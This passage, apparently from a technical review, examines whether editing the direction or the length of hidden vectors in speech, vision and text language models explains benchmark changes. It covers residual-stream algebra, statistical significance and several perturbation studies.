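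The Bottom3 version of angle projection corrected all four answers, the All version corrected two, and each version of norm matching corrected one. The model had answered all four questions wrong when they were given as speech, so these examples can only show corrections. The score tables show that the edits must also have made some correct answers wrong, but Xiang and colleagues print no examples of those.

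### How certain the changes are

The test has few questions for changes this small. All 30 scores in the first of the two score tables correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 553. The score of 45.75, for example, is 253 correct answers. With n questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of one score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.4 and n = 553, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4 points either way. Two independent scores would have to differ by almost 6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only the 7.78-point loss in Qwen2.5-7B clearly exceeds that, and two losses of 5.79 points in the Llama models are borderline.

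This calculation is too strict, because the edited and unedited models answered the same questions. A paired comparison uses only the questions whose result changed. Llama3.1-8B with LoRA went from 253 correct answers to 272, a net gain of 19. If the edit corrected 19 answers and spoiled none, that would be strong evidence that it helped. If it corrected 119 and spoiled 100, the gain could easily be due to chance. Xiang and colleagues report only the totals, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

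McNemar's test is the standard method for such pairs. At the usual 5% level, a net gain of 19 questions is significant only if the edit changed the result on no more than about 84 questions. For the net gain of nine in Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, the limit is about 17. Qwen2-Audio's gain of five would fall just short of significance even if the edit had made no correct answers wrong. The limit is highest for the fully tuned Qwen model, whose net gain of 28 under Bottom3 would be significant with up to about 190 changed results.

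The counts of gains and losses are informative only for norm matching. Angle projection had six gains and three losses, which prove little, because a fair coin gives at least six heads in nine tosses about a quarter of the time. Norm matching had one gain in ten results, and a fair coin gives at most one head in ten tosses only about 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence against norm matching, because the ten results come from five models and the two tests of one model are likely to go the same way.

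The variation between checkpoints is another way to judge the size of the gains. The fully tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.17, 33.82, 36.35, 32.19 and 33.45 on spoken sd-qa over its five checkpoints. Xiang and colleagues edited the last one, which was the second weakest. The best edited score, 38.70, is 5.25 points above that baseline but only 2.35 above the best checkpoint. Llama3.1-8B with LoRA varied less, from 43.58 to 45.75, and its edited score of 49.19 is 3.44 points above its best checkpoint.

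Xiang and colleagues report two different sets of sd-qa scores for the unedited Qwen2-Audio and do not explain why they differ. Its speech score is 43.58 in a general comparison of public models and 35.08 in the editing test, a difference of 47 questions. Its text score is 63.83 in one place and 58.77 in the other. If the edited runs used the same settings as the baseline of 35.08, the comparison within the editing test is still fair. Against the higher baseline, all four edited speech scores would be more than seven points lower.

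The scores also depend on how the answers are marked. The official sd-qa score averages the scores from two automatic judges, a GPT model and PANDA, a program that compares each answer with a reference. In an earlier version of *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) scored the same spoken answers from Qwen2-Audio at 41.77 with PANDA and 29.66 with GPT, a larger difference than any edit produced.

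Xiang and colleagues probably used PANDA alone. They chose parts of VoiceBench that can be scored without another language model, and averaging two judges would have made some of their 30 scores correspond to a number of correct answers ending in a half. PANDA's verdicts matched those of human judges on 94% of the 50 answers that Chen and colleagues checked. PANDA is strict, but the effect should mostly cancel out when it marks answers from both before and after an edit, unless the edit also changes how the model words its answers.

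Xiang and colleagues report no confidence intervals and no control for the direction of the edit. Statistics could show at most that an edit changed the score. Showing that the text direction was responsible requires a control, such as turning the same vectors by the same angle towards a random direction or towards the vector of a different word.

In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared four speech models with pipelines that transcribe the speech first. He reported bootstrap intervals for the agreement between systems and used McNemar's test, corrected for the number of comparisons. In two of the models, he also erased the hidden-state directions from which a simple classifier could predict the transcript. As a control, he erased 159 random directions, the same number as in one of the text conditions. He concluded that the models need these text representations to do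 their tasks. A similar control would show whether angle projection helps because of where it points the vectors.

### Transcribing the question first

A pipeline of Whisper and the untuned language model scored 63.83 on sd-qa with Qwen2.5-7B and 58.23 with Llama3.1-8B. No edited model came close to the Qwen pipeline's score, and the best edited Llama model scored nine points below the Llama pipeline.

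Much of this shortfall comes from text ability that the models lost in training. The table splits the difference between each pipeline's score and the unedited speech score into the modality gap and the part that remains when the input is text.

| Model | Pipeline | Pipeline minus text score | Text score minus speech score | Best change from angle projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 63.83 | 20.25 | 10.13 | +5.25 |
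| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 63.83 | 15.91 | 9.04 | +1.63 |
| Llama3.1-8B, full | 58.23 | 17.18 | 4.52 | −2.53 |
| Llama3.1-8B, LoRA | 58.23 | 5.07 | 7.41 | +3.44 |

In three of the four models, the loss on text is larger than the modality gap. The opposite is true across all of VoiceBench, with about 9 points lost on text and 16 on speech. Even if an edit closed the modality gap completely, Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA would still be 16 points behind its pipeline. The text vectors used as templates came from the same weakened models. This limits the fully tuned Llama most, since it answered only 41% of the written questions and had only 4.5 points to gain.

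The score of 58.23 may also understate the Llama pipeline's performance. Chen and colleagues report 70.44 on sd-qa for the same combination of Whisper-large-v3 and Llama-3.1-8B. On the other four parts of the benchmark, their scores are within two points of Xiang and colleagues' scores. The choice of judge does not explain the gap on sd-qa, because Chen and colleagues had earlier found 72.33 for this pipeline with PANDA alone.

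Not every speech model falls so far behind a pipeline. In Billa's tests, the speech model Ultravox, which contains Llama-3.1-8B, correctly answered 37.5% of the spoken questions in the trivia set TriviaQA, while a pipeline of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 38.8%. When Ultravox and a pipeline built on the same language model both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, and in 81% of those shared errors the transcript was correct. Ultravox had evidently recovered the words, and its language model then made the same mistake it would have made if given the text.

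Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, agreed less with its matched pipeline and answered only 8.2% of the trivia questions. Billa attributes this to weak factual recall in Qwen2-Audio's older language model rather than a failure to process the audio. But with the same weights, it answered 59% of the sd-qa questions when they were written and 35% when they were spoken. It could therefore recall many answers that it failed to give to the spoken questions, which suggests that weak recall is only part of the problem, at least for sd-qa. The gap between its written and spoken scores was the widest of the five edited models, and angle projection closed at most 4% of it.

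## What changing a vector's length does

Norm matching lowered the score in nine of its ten tests, even though all five models normalize a vector before passing it to each block. Normalization removes the new length from the next block's input, but the residual stream keeps it. The length then affects how far the outputs of later blocks can turn the vector.

### Length and later updates

Let x be the vector at one position in a pre-norm model, and let u = f(Norm(x)) be the output of the next block. The model adds u to the stream, which becomes x + u. Now suppose we multiply x by a positive number α before the block. Norm(αx) equals Norm(x), so the block receives the same input and produces the same u. The stream becomes

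αx + u = α(x + u/α).

The α in front of the bracket changes only the vector's length, so the next normalization removes it. Inside the bracket, the update is now u/α. For the blocks that follow, making a vector four times as long therefore has the same effect as keeping its original length and dividing every later update at that position by four.

If u is at right angles to x, it turns the vector by an angle φ, where

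tan φ = ‖u‖ / (α‖x‖).

The table shows how updates of length 5 affect a vector x of length 10, and how they affect x when it is shortened to 2.5 or lengthened to 40. The last column adds four such updates, all at right angles to x and to one another.

| Length of the vector | Turn after one update | Turn after four updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.6° | 45.0° |
| 2.5 | 63.4° | 76.0° |
| 40 | 7.1° | 14.0° |

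The last column simplifies by keeping the updates the same in all three rows. In a real model, the second block after the edit already receives a vector with a different direction, so it produces a different output. The difference may grow or shrink in later blocks.

Other tokens feel the edit only after a delay. Attention computes what it takes from a position using that position's normalized vector, so the first attention block after the edit passes on exactly what it would have passed on anyway. Later attention blocks pass on something different, because by then the edited vector has turned by a different amount. A last normalization before the output removes the length again. (Without it, a longer final vector would sharpen the output probabilities, as a lower temperature does.)

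A block can erase content from the stream by adding a vector with a component in the opposite direction. Suppose that x = (10, 0) and a block adds (−10, 5). The result is (0, 5), so the old content is gone. If we first lengthen x to (40, 0), the same update gives (30, 5), and most of the old content survives. If we instead shorten x to (2.5, 0), the update overshoots and gives (−7.5, 5), which reverses the sign of the old content.

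Norm matching might do harm because it changes the length of the speech vectors at certain positions but not the size of the updates there. The lengths and update sizes developed together during training, so later blocks may turn the changed vectors too far or not far enough.

This explanation is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it. In an exact pre-norm model, rescaling has no other way to affect the answer, so the mechanism is hardly in doubt. But the algebra doesn't establish whether the effect was large enough to account for the lost points, some of which may be due to chance. If it was, the harm should increase with the ratio between the text and speech lengths, and an edit followed by many blocks should do more harm than one followed by few. Testing the first prediction requires knowing the lengths.

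### Speech and text lengths in three models

Hsu and colleagues compared speech and text vectors in four open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. They used two sets of questions that exist in both written and spoken form. The first, SpeechMMLU, is a spoken version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The second, which they call BBH, is the part of VoiceBench adapted from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Its 1,000 questions cover adjective order, navigation, the plausibility of statements about sport, and chains of people who accuse each other of lying.

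For three of the models, they report the lengths of the vectors entering each block, before and after normalization. They took the median length over the tokens of each question and averaged it over 300 questions from each set.

| Model | Before normalization, last block | Speech length divided by text length, after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech 170–180, text 226–227 | 0.97 to 1.25 |
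| MiniCPM-o | Speech 535–553, text 675–718 | Differs by a factor of at most 1.6 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 40–45 | 0.64 to 1.08 |

In Qwen2-Audio, speech vectors were up to 45 times as long as text vectors before normalization, and the lengths differed by at most 25% after it. By the last block, the text vectors were longer by about a quarter to a third. MiniCPM-o's text vectors were also longer at the last block. Whether speech vectors are longer or shorter than text vectors therefore depends on the block, so the factor that norm matching applies can be above 1 at one block and far below 1 at another.

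Normalization first gives every vector the same length, but the learned gains applied next make the lengths differ again. In LLaMA-Omni, every vector has a length of √4,096, or 64, before the gains. Afterwards, the lengths were about 20 to 35 in most blocks. One vector can end up longer than another if it has more of its content in coordinates with large gains.

The remaining difference of up to 25% in Qwen2-Audio is therefore one of direction, which norm matching could not remove. Every normalization removes the 45-fold difference in length, so that difference can only matter by changing how far each update turns the vector. An update one-tenth as long as a speech vector and at right angles to it turns that vector by 5.7 degrees. If norm matching first shrinks the vector to 1/45 of its length, the same update is 4.5 times as long as the vector and turns it by 77 degrees.

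Norm matching lowered Qwen2-Audio's score by less than two points, compared with losses of up to 7.8 points in the models that Xiang and colleagues trained themselves. This counts against the explanation, which suggests that Qwen2-Audio should lose the most of all the models they edited, but not decisively. The mismatch depends on the block, and they may have edited a layer where the two lengths were close. At a ratio of 0.75, for example, the edit would lengthen speech vectors by only a third, and an update that had turned a vector by 5.7 degrees would then turn it by 4.3.

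Measuring vector lengths in the trained models would show whether Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which lost the most, also had the largest length mismatch at the edited positions. Averages over whole questions are not enough, since Bottom3 changes only three positions and those may be unusual.

### Matching means and standard deviations

Hsu and colleagues adjusted Qwen2.5-Omni's speech vectors to match the means and standard deviations of its text vectors, which changed more than the speech vectors' length. The model's score on spoken BBH questions fell by 15.5 percentage points when they did this at the input layer and by 1.1 points at the last layer.

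An adjustment of this kind usually works on one coordinate at a time. For coordinate k of a speech vector s, it gives

s′ₖ = mₖ(text) + SDₖ(text) · (sₖ − mₖ(speech)) / SDₖ(speech),

where mₖ is the mean of that coordinate and SDₖ its standard deviation. Suppose that the two coordinates of the speech vectors have means of 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, and that those of the text vectors have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 2. The speech vector (3, 4) then becomes (5, 2). Its length increases by only 8%, from 5 to about 5.4, but its direction turns by 31 degrees.

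The 15.5-point loss at the input therefore can't be attributed to length. The experiment would be closer to a test of length if the adjustment used one mean and one standard deviation for all of a vector's coordinates. Subtracting that mean would change little, because hidden vectors have almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1), at least in the text models that Gupta and colleagues examined. The rest of the adjustment would rescale the vector. Hsu and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

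The contrast between the two layers matches the derivation's prediction for a change in length, but a change in direction should produce the same contrast, because an early edit of either kind passes through more blocks. If the test used the whole set, the loss at the last layer is 11 questions, which is few enough to be due to chance.

Making speech vectors statistically resemble text vectors can make a model worse. In the experiment, the typical values of the speech vectors moved closer to those of text, but accuracy fell. A model trained on speech vectors has weights fitted to their means and spreads, and moving the vectors towards text takes them away from those values. Norm matching also replaces a property of speech vectors, their length, with that of text vectors, so the same objection may apply to it.

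### Long image tokens

Vision-language models have the same three parts as the speech models: an encoder, an adapter and a language model. The encoder divides an image into patches, and the adapter turns each patch into a vector, called an image token, that takes the place of a token embedding. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) connected three image encoders to three language models and found that image tokens were longer than text tokens in all nine combinations, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Some image tokens exceeded a length of 100,000 with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B, while the longest with OLMo-7B reached about 1,000.

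The extra length came from all the coordinates being larger, as if someone had multiplied an ordinary vector by a large number, rather than from a few extreme coordinates. Krojer and colleagues plotted the coordinates of the longest image token in each combination, and the values followed an approximately bell-shaped curve.

Training changed only the adapters in these models, not the language models. A language model that had learned only from text could therefore use vectors far longer than any text embedding. A language model judge gave the captions an average score of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for a fully trained vision-language model. This is good evidence that a pre-norm model can extract content from a vector of almost any length, since the first normalization discards the length and keeps the direction.

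Krojer and colleagues also compared each token's vector at later layers with its input vector. The cosine between the two often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens, but often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers for image tokens.

The derivation predicts such a difference. When a block adds a perpendicular update of length 1, a text embedding of length 0.8 turns by about 51 degrees, but an image token of length 100 turns by only about 0.6 degrees. An image token of length 100,000 turns by the same 0.6 degrees even when the perpendicular update has length 1,000.

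Krojer and colleagues instead attribute the stability to the image encoder, which has already combined information from across the picture. They think an image token therefore arrives in the state that a text token reaches only after several layers, and needs less processing. In support, they found that image tokens at the input were most similar to text vectors from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. The two explanations may both be correct. One way to test them would be to shorten the image tokens to the length of text tokens at the input. If the image tokens then turned as much as text tokens do, length was responsible for most of the stability.

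In Qwen2-VL, a public model whose language model was also trained on images, the cosine between an image token and its input vector fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers. Joint training might have shortened the image tokens, enlarged the updates or taught the model to do more work at those positions. The results do not show which of these happened, and the length measurements cover only the nine combinations with unchanged language models.

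In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed that image tokens with long embeddings make models worse at spatial questions, such as whether one object is to the left of another. They studied LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model. For 5,000 captioned images, the embeddings had lengths between about 10 and 1,000 for image tokens and between about 0.3 and 1 for text tokens.

Before any vector lengths were changed, randomly shuffling the image tokens as they entered the language model at inference time had surprisingly little effect. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about the contents of images, fell from 61.4% to 58.6%, and it fell by less than one point on three other tests. The model evidently made little use of token order, although that order is how it knows where each image patch belongs.

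Qi and colleagues then normalized the image tokens to bring their lengths close to those of text, which averaged 0.83. They tested the result on 3,000 questions about position in simple drawings of coloured shapes, and on the standard benchmarks. In another variant, they also supplied features from intermediate layers of the image encoder.

| Test | LLaVA 1.5 | Normalized | Normalized, with intermediate features |
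|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, all questions | 56.63 | 59.30 | 64.80 |
| Drawings, absolute position by colour | 79.60 | 88.00 | 87.80 |
| Drawings, relative position by shape | 34.40 | 32.80 | 40.80 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.59 | 59.91 | 58.69 |
| GQA | 61.46 | 62.04 | 62.52 |

Normalization alone added 2.7 points on the drawings and 3.3 on CV-Bench 2D, a test that includes spatial relations. Most of the gain on the drawings came from questions that identified an object by its colour, while accuracy fell slightly on questions about the relative position of shapes.

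These models were retrained, however, rather than edited copies of LLaVA. Qi and colleagues repeated LLaVA's two-stage training with the same data, so the weights could adapt to the shorter image tokens. A speech model's weights have no chance to adapt when norm matching is applied at inference time. The improvement is evidence that matching lengths can help a model that is trained with the matched lengths, and it doesn't contradict the finding that imposing new lengths on a finished model usually harms it. Retraining also introduces variation, and each variant has only one reported score per test.

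The proposed mechanism is doubtful too. LLaVA's language model represents order by rotary position embedding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their positions. Attention scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a query vector q from one with a key vector k from the other:

score = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos φ / √d.

Here φ is the angle between the rotated vectors. Qi and colleagues argue that long image tokens produce long keys and therefore very large attention scores, and that the model learns to suppress these scores, which also weakens the effect of position. But LLaVA's language model descends from Llama and applies RMSNorm before computing queries and keys, so multiplying an image token by 100 leaves its key unchanged in the first layer.

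The derivation also suggests another explanation for this result. Rotary embedding acts inside attention, so an image token can acquire information about its neighbours and its position only through an update added to the residual stream. If the token is a hundred times longer than the update, the addition has little effect on the next block. Shorter tokens would take up more of this information, which would explain why shortening them helps with spatial questions in particular. This explanation is inferred from the algebra, and Qi and colleagues did not test it.

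### Very long first tokens

Text models also produce a few extremely long vectors. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) traced them through many models in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector averaged 3.5 in length before the MLP block of layer 2 and 932 after it. The vectors of ordinary tokens later in the text averaged about 47 at the same layer. The vector for the first full stop in a text also became very long, whatever came before it.

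The direction of a token's vector triggers the change in its length. Wang and colleagues approximated the MLP block by a matrix and found one input direction that the matrix stretches enormously. A token has a large component along this direction in first position and usually a much smaller one in second position. Direction can affect length in this way because a block can produce an update of any size from an input of fixed size.

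All the resulting vectors point in almost the same direction. Among token vectors longer than 500 in 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the angle between two vectors averaged 3.1 degrees. After normalization, the next blocks therefore receive nearly the same input from each vector, regardless of which word the token represents.

The length helps keep that direction fixed. A perpendicular update of length 50 would turn an ordinary vector of length 47 by about 47 degrees, but a vector of length 932 by only 3 degrees. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues observed that layers 3 to 30 barely changed the long vectors. Layer 31 then removed the excess length by adding a vector in the opposite direction.

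Such a cancellation only works if the token's embedding has the right length. Suppose an embedding arrives at layer 31 with length 900, and the layer adds a vector of about the same length in the opposite direction. Halving the embedding just before this layer doesn't change the normalized input, so the layer still adds the same vector. The sum then has a length of about 450 and points opposite to the original embedding. Changing the length of these tokens' embeddings could therefore do considerable damage even in a model that normalizes before every block.

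Wang and colleagues eliminated the extreme token lengths by removing the component along the direction that triggers the growth, just before the MLP block of layer 2. The model's final outputs then had an abnormal scale, and its text became random. The trained model clearly depended on the long tokens, but it isn't clear that it depended on their length, because without the huge update the first token also lost the direction that all the long tokens share. Shortening the first token's vector after layer 2 without changing its direction would be a cleaner test.

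A language model can work without extremely long hidden vectors. Wang and colleagues found no very long first-token vectors in Mistral, which restricts attention to a sliding window, and no very long vectors at any position in BERT or two related models, which read text in both directions. Where very long vectors occur, they appear early in training. In the Pythia models, they were present after 5,000 of 143,000 steps.

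Norm matching could accidentally use one of these text tokens as its template. Based on the figures for Llama 2, the edit would then stretch an ordinary speech vector to about twenty times its usual length, and later layers could barely change its direction. Full stops are more likely to cause this than the first token of a prompt, which usually belongs to the chat format and has no spoken counterpart.

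### A count in the length of a vector

A vector's length can also represent a quantity. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that has to count the spaces in a text using a single attention layer, with no residual connection or MLP. In the simplest version, attention sums a fixed vector A from an end marker and one copy of a vector C for each space. If there are n spaces and no letters contribute, the sum is A + nC. Each additional space moves the sum the same distance further from A, and a linear readout recovers n exactly.

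Normalizing the sum discards its length, but the count survives as an angle. If A and C are at right angles and C is ω times as long as A, the normalized vector lies at an angle

θₙ = arctan(ωn)

from A. For ω = 0.1, five spaces give 26.6 degrees, ten give 45 degrees and twenty give 63.4 degrees. The fixed vector A is essential. Without it, every sum nC would point the same way, and normalization would erase the count.

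The steps between neighbouring counts become smaller as n grows. Going from five spaces to six adds 4.4 degrees, while going from twenty to twenty-one adds only 1.1. A linear readout can then give the right count only after rounding, and longer texts require longer parameter vectors. For texts of up to L tokens, Shaffy and colleagues prove that the necessary vector length grows as L^(3/2) with plain normalization but only as L^(3/4) if the normalization has learned gains and shifts. A model with standard softmax attention and no normalization needs growth proportional to L. If L increases a hundredfold, the necessary vector length increases by factors of 1,000, about 32 and 100, respectively. Normalization with gains and shifts therefore requires less parameter growth than softmax attention alone, even though it discards the length of the sum. In the simplest version, which uses linear attention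 without normalization, the parameters need not grow with L.

These proofs concern the parameters such a small model could have, and they don't show that large language models count this way. But the sum A + nC has the same form as a residual stream to which blocks add their outputs, so the example shows what rescaling could do to stored information. Multiplying the finished sum by any positive number doesn't change the angle or the count. But if A is doubled before attention adds one vector for each of ten spaces, the angle changes from 45 degrees to 26.6, and the readout would give a count of five.

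## Direction against length in controlled comparisons

A fair comparison of direction and length needs edits of equal size, but angle projection and norm matching moved the speech vectors by different distances. In text models, researchers who controlled for the size of the edit, or tried a wide range of sizes, mostly found that direction influences the output much more than length does. The main exception is TinyLlama, a small model.

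### Edits of equal size

Turning a vector of length r by an angle θ moves it by 2r sin(θ/2), and multiplying it by a positive number c moves it by |c − 1| r. The distances are equal when c = 1 ± 2 sin(θ/2). A turn of 30 degrees moves the vector by 0.52r, and so does multiplying it by 1.52 or 0.48.

| Turn | Distance moved | Equal stretch | Equal shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17r | × 1.17 | × 0.83 |
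| 30° | 0.52r | × 1.52 | × 0.48 |
| 60° | 1.00r | × 2.00 | × 0 |
| 90° | 1.41r | × 2.41 | None |
| 180° | 2.00r | × 3.00 | None |

Shrinking a vector cannot move it as far as turning it by more than 60 degrees, because even shrinking it to zero moves it only by its length, r. For larger angles, the formula gives a negative c, which reverses the vector's direction.

Two edits of equal size may differ in importance. A vector can get longer in only one direction but can turn in thousands, and a model may depend on some of these far more than others. Short sideways moves can matter when hidden states share a large common component. For example, if the shared component is 10, turning (10, 1) by about 11 degrees moves it 2 units to (10, −1), while stretching it by 2 units moves it further from (10, −1).

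### Random changes in Pythia

Vardhan and Teja compared random changes of direction and length, matched in size, in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model. At each of layers 8 to 15, where vectors are typically 15 to 25 long, they moved every token's vector by the same distance δ. They either turned the vector toward a random perpendicular direction or changed its length, choosing at random whether to stretch or shrink it. For a vector of length 20, δ = 5 means a turn of about 14 degrees, or multiplication by 1.25 or 0.75.

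They measured the damage in two ways. The first was the model's loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, which rises as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. The unedited model's loss was 4.11. The second was a test of whether the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs".

| δ | Loss added by length changes | Loss added by turns | Grammar score after length changes | Grammar score after turns |
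|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | – | – |

Turning the vectors added about 43 times as much loss as changing their length at δ = 1, but only 1.4 times as much at δ = 20. The ratio falls partly because the turned model has little predictive ability left at large δ. A model that gave equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, and the turned model is already worse than that at δ = 10. The rows up to δ = 5 are therefore the most informative. At δ = 20, shrinking also reverses any vector shorter than 20, although Vardhan and Teja state that δ never exceeded a vector's length.

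The grammar test gave the opposite result. At δ = 5, length changes lowered accuracy by 20.4 points, or about 41 of the 200 pairs, while direction changes lowered it by 1.6 points, or about three pairs. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length represents a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure, which a model needs to match a verb to its subject. They found a correlation of 0.14 between length and depth, which length changes reduced to 0.04, but even the original correlation accounts for only 2% of the variation in length. A classifier identified a word's part of speech with 81.6% accuracy from direction alone and 29.7% from length alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

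The random choice between stretching and shrinking may also have contributed. An edit that lowers the probability of both sentences in a pair by the same factor does not change which one is more probable. But if the edit stretched the vectors of one sentence and shrank those of the other, the two probabilities could change by different amounts, and this could hide the small difference due to grammar. Vardhan and Teja do not say whether both sentences of a pair received the same change.

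### Repairing the damage

Vardhan and Teja then tried to trace how each kind of damage spreads. They saved the outputs of the attention blocks from an unedited run and inserted them into an edited run with δ = 5. In a separate test, they did the same with the outputs of the LayerNorm operations in layers 8 to 15. The table gives the added loss before and after each repair.

| Repair | Damage from turns | Damage from length changes |
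|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 3.61 → 2.58 (28.4% recovered) | 0.68 → 0.58 (15.2% recovered) |
| LayerNorm outputs | 3.61 → 3.11 (13.7% recovered) | 0.68 → 0.48 (29.9% recovered) |

They conclude that changes in direction do much of their damage through attention and that changes in length do part of theirs through LayerNorm, though each route accounts for only about 30% of the damage.

The two routes overlap because attention takes its input from a LayerNorm. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs gives attention its original input in those layers, so it should repair attention too. Yet it recovered less than half as much of the damage from turns as restoring attention did. This may be because the MLP blocks partly correct a turned vector when they receive it, which restoring their original input would prevent. Vardhan and Teja did not test this.

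LayerNorm's role in the damage from length changes also needs careful interpretation. Rescaling a vector doesn't change the next LayerNorm output, only later ones. Restoring those later outputs keeps the blocks' updates in layers 8 to 15 normal but leaves the residual stream with the wrong length, which may be why most of the damage remained.

The edits started equal in size but diverged as the model processed them. With δ = 5, the turned vectors were 35.9 units from their original positions by layer 15, and the rescaled ones were 12.7 units away. Eight random steps of length 5 would add up to roughly 11 to 14 units without amplification, so by that point the model had greatly amplified the turns but not the length changes. By the last layer, the distances were 123.8 units for the turned vectors and 38.9 for the rescaled ones.

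Vardhan and Teja give this as one reason why equal distances need not mean equal importance. They also note that they turned vectors in random directions, and that turning them towards meaningful directions might have different effects.

### The reversal in TinyLlama

At δ = 2, turning the vectors added 57 times as much loss as changing their length in the larger Pythia-1.4B, compared with 23 times in Pythia-410M. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction may matter more in larger models. Vector length could also explain the increase. If the larger model has longer vectors, the same δ is a smaller relative change, and smaller changes gave higher ratios in Pythia-410M.

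OPT-1.3B, another model with LayerNorm, had a ratio of 33 at δ = 2. But repairing attention recovered more of the damage from changes in length (34.4%) than from changes in direction (27.0%), the reverse of the result in Pythia.

In TinyLlama-1.1B, changes in length did about five times as much damage as changes in direction. Vardhan and Teja think the cause is probably TinyLlama's use of RMSNorm. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the formulas, since RMSNorm removes the length of its input just as LayerNorm does.

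TinyLlama's vectors may be shorter. Suppose a vector has length 1.5 and δ = 2. Rotating it by that distance turns it 84 degrees, but shrinking it by that distance multiplies it by −0.33, which reverses it. Half of the supposed length changes would then change direction more than the rotations do. Vardhan and Teja don't report TinyLlama's vector lengths, so this is a guess, but measuring them would show whether it is possible.

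*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds direction more important than length, as Vardhan and Teja did in Pythia. It attributes the difference to normalization keeping hidden states within a narrow range of lengths. That description fits the normalized copies that blocks receive, but Gupta and colleagues found that lengths in the residual stream itself vary widely.

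A stricter design would also control for the direction of the turn. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compares every swap to a chosen direction with four random controls that have the same angle of turn, distance moved and final length. Any effect larger than those of the controls must then come from the chosen direction.

### Swapping only direction or only length

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) turned vectors towards meaningful targets instead of random ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B short problems, such as which month comes four months after March. The set had 144 problems about months, 49 about days of the week and 144 about hours on a clock. The models answered between 70% and 95% of the month problems correctly.

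At each layer, Haim and McNamee averaged the hidden states for each starting month at the word naming that month. They also averaged the states at the last token of the prompt, grouped by the month the model was about to give as its answer. To push a state from one month to another, they added the difference between the two months' averages. Editing the starting month changed the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while editing the last token changed it mainly in the last third.

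A second set of tests changed direction and length separately. The direction swap used angle projection and the length swap used norm matching, but both replaced the text vector with the average for another month.

Direction swaps worked at the last token in the late layers but had little effect in any layer at the words of the problem. Length swaps had almost no effect at either position. The day and clock problems gave the same pattern.

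The result for length is weaker than it looks, because the vectors for the twelve months in the same sentence may well be nearly equal in length, in which case swapping lengths would change little. Haim and McNamee do not report how much the lengths differed.

It is puzzling that direction swaps mostly failed at the words of the problem, while adding a difference of averages worked. In an early layer, the vector for "March" should be close to the average for "March", so adding the difference between the "April" and "March" averages brings it close to the "April" average. The direction swap does the same, apart from a possible difference in length. The swap also discards whatever makes one occurrence of "March" different from another, and the model may need that information.

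This matters for speech because Xiang and colleagues also edited the words of a question, and angle projection did change the scores in their experiment. Their speech vectors may have started much further from the text vectors than the vector for "March" is from the vector for "April".

In separate tests on Wikipedia text, Haim and McNamee compared hidden states with the models' next-token predictions. In late layers, hidden states with similar directions tended to go with similar predictions. Euclidean distance, which also depends on length, indicated similar predictions much less reliably. These tests support the importance of direction near the output, but they didn't edit the hidden states and show only a correlation.

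### Length as a temperature

Haim and McNamee suggest that the final step of the model explains why length has so little effect on the answer. This step multiplies the final hidden state h by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities:

p = softmax(W h) = softmax(‖h‖ · W u), where u = h/‖h‖.

In this formula, the length scales all the logits equally, so it acts like an inverse temperature. Changing the length makes the model more or less certain without changing the order of the tokens. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Doubling the length doubles the logits to 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%.

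The formula omits the final normalization, which Llama, Qwen and Pythia models all apply before this step, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes. With normalization included, the logit of token t has the form that *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) derives:

z_t = (u_t · h) / σ(h) + a constant for token t.

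Here u_t is a fixed vector for token t that includes the learned gains, and σ(h) measures the scale of h. Doubling h doubles both u_t · h and σ(h), so the logit stays the same. The length of the state that leaves the last block therefore can't act as a temperature.

If h is instead the state after normalization, the temperature formula is correct, but the model cannot set the length freely, because any remaining differences in length come from the gains and depend only on direction.

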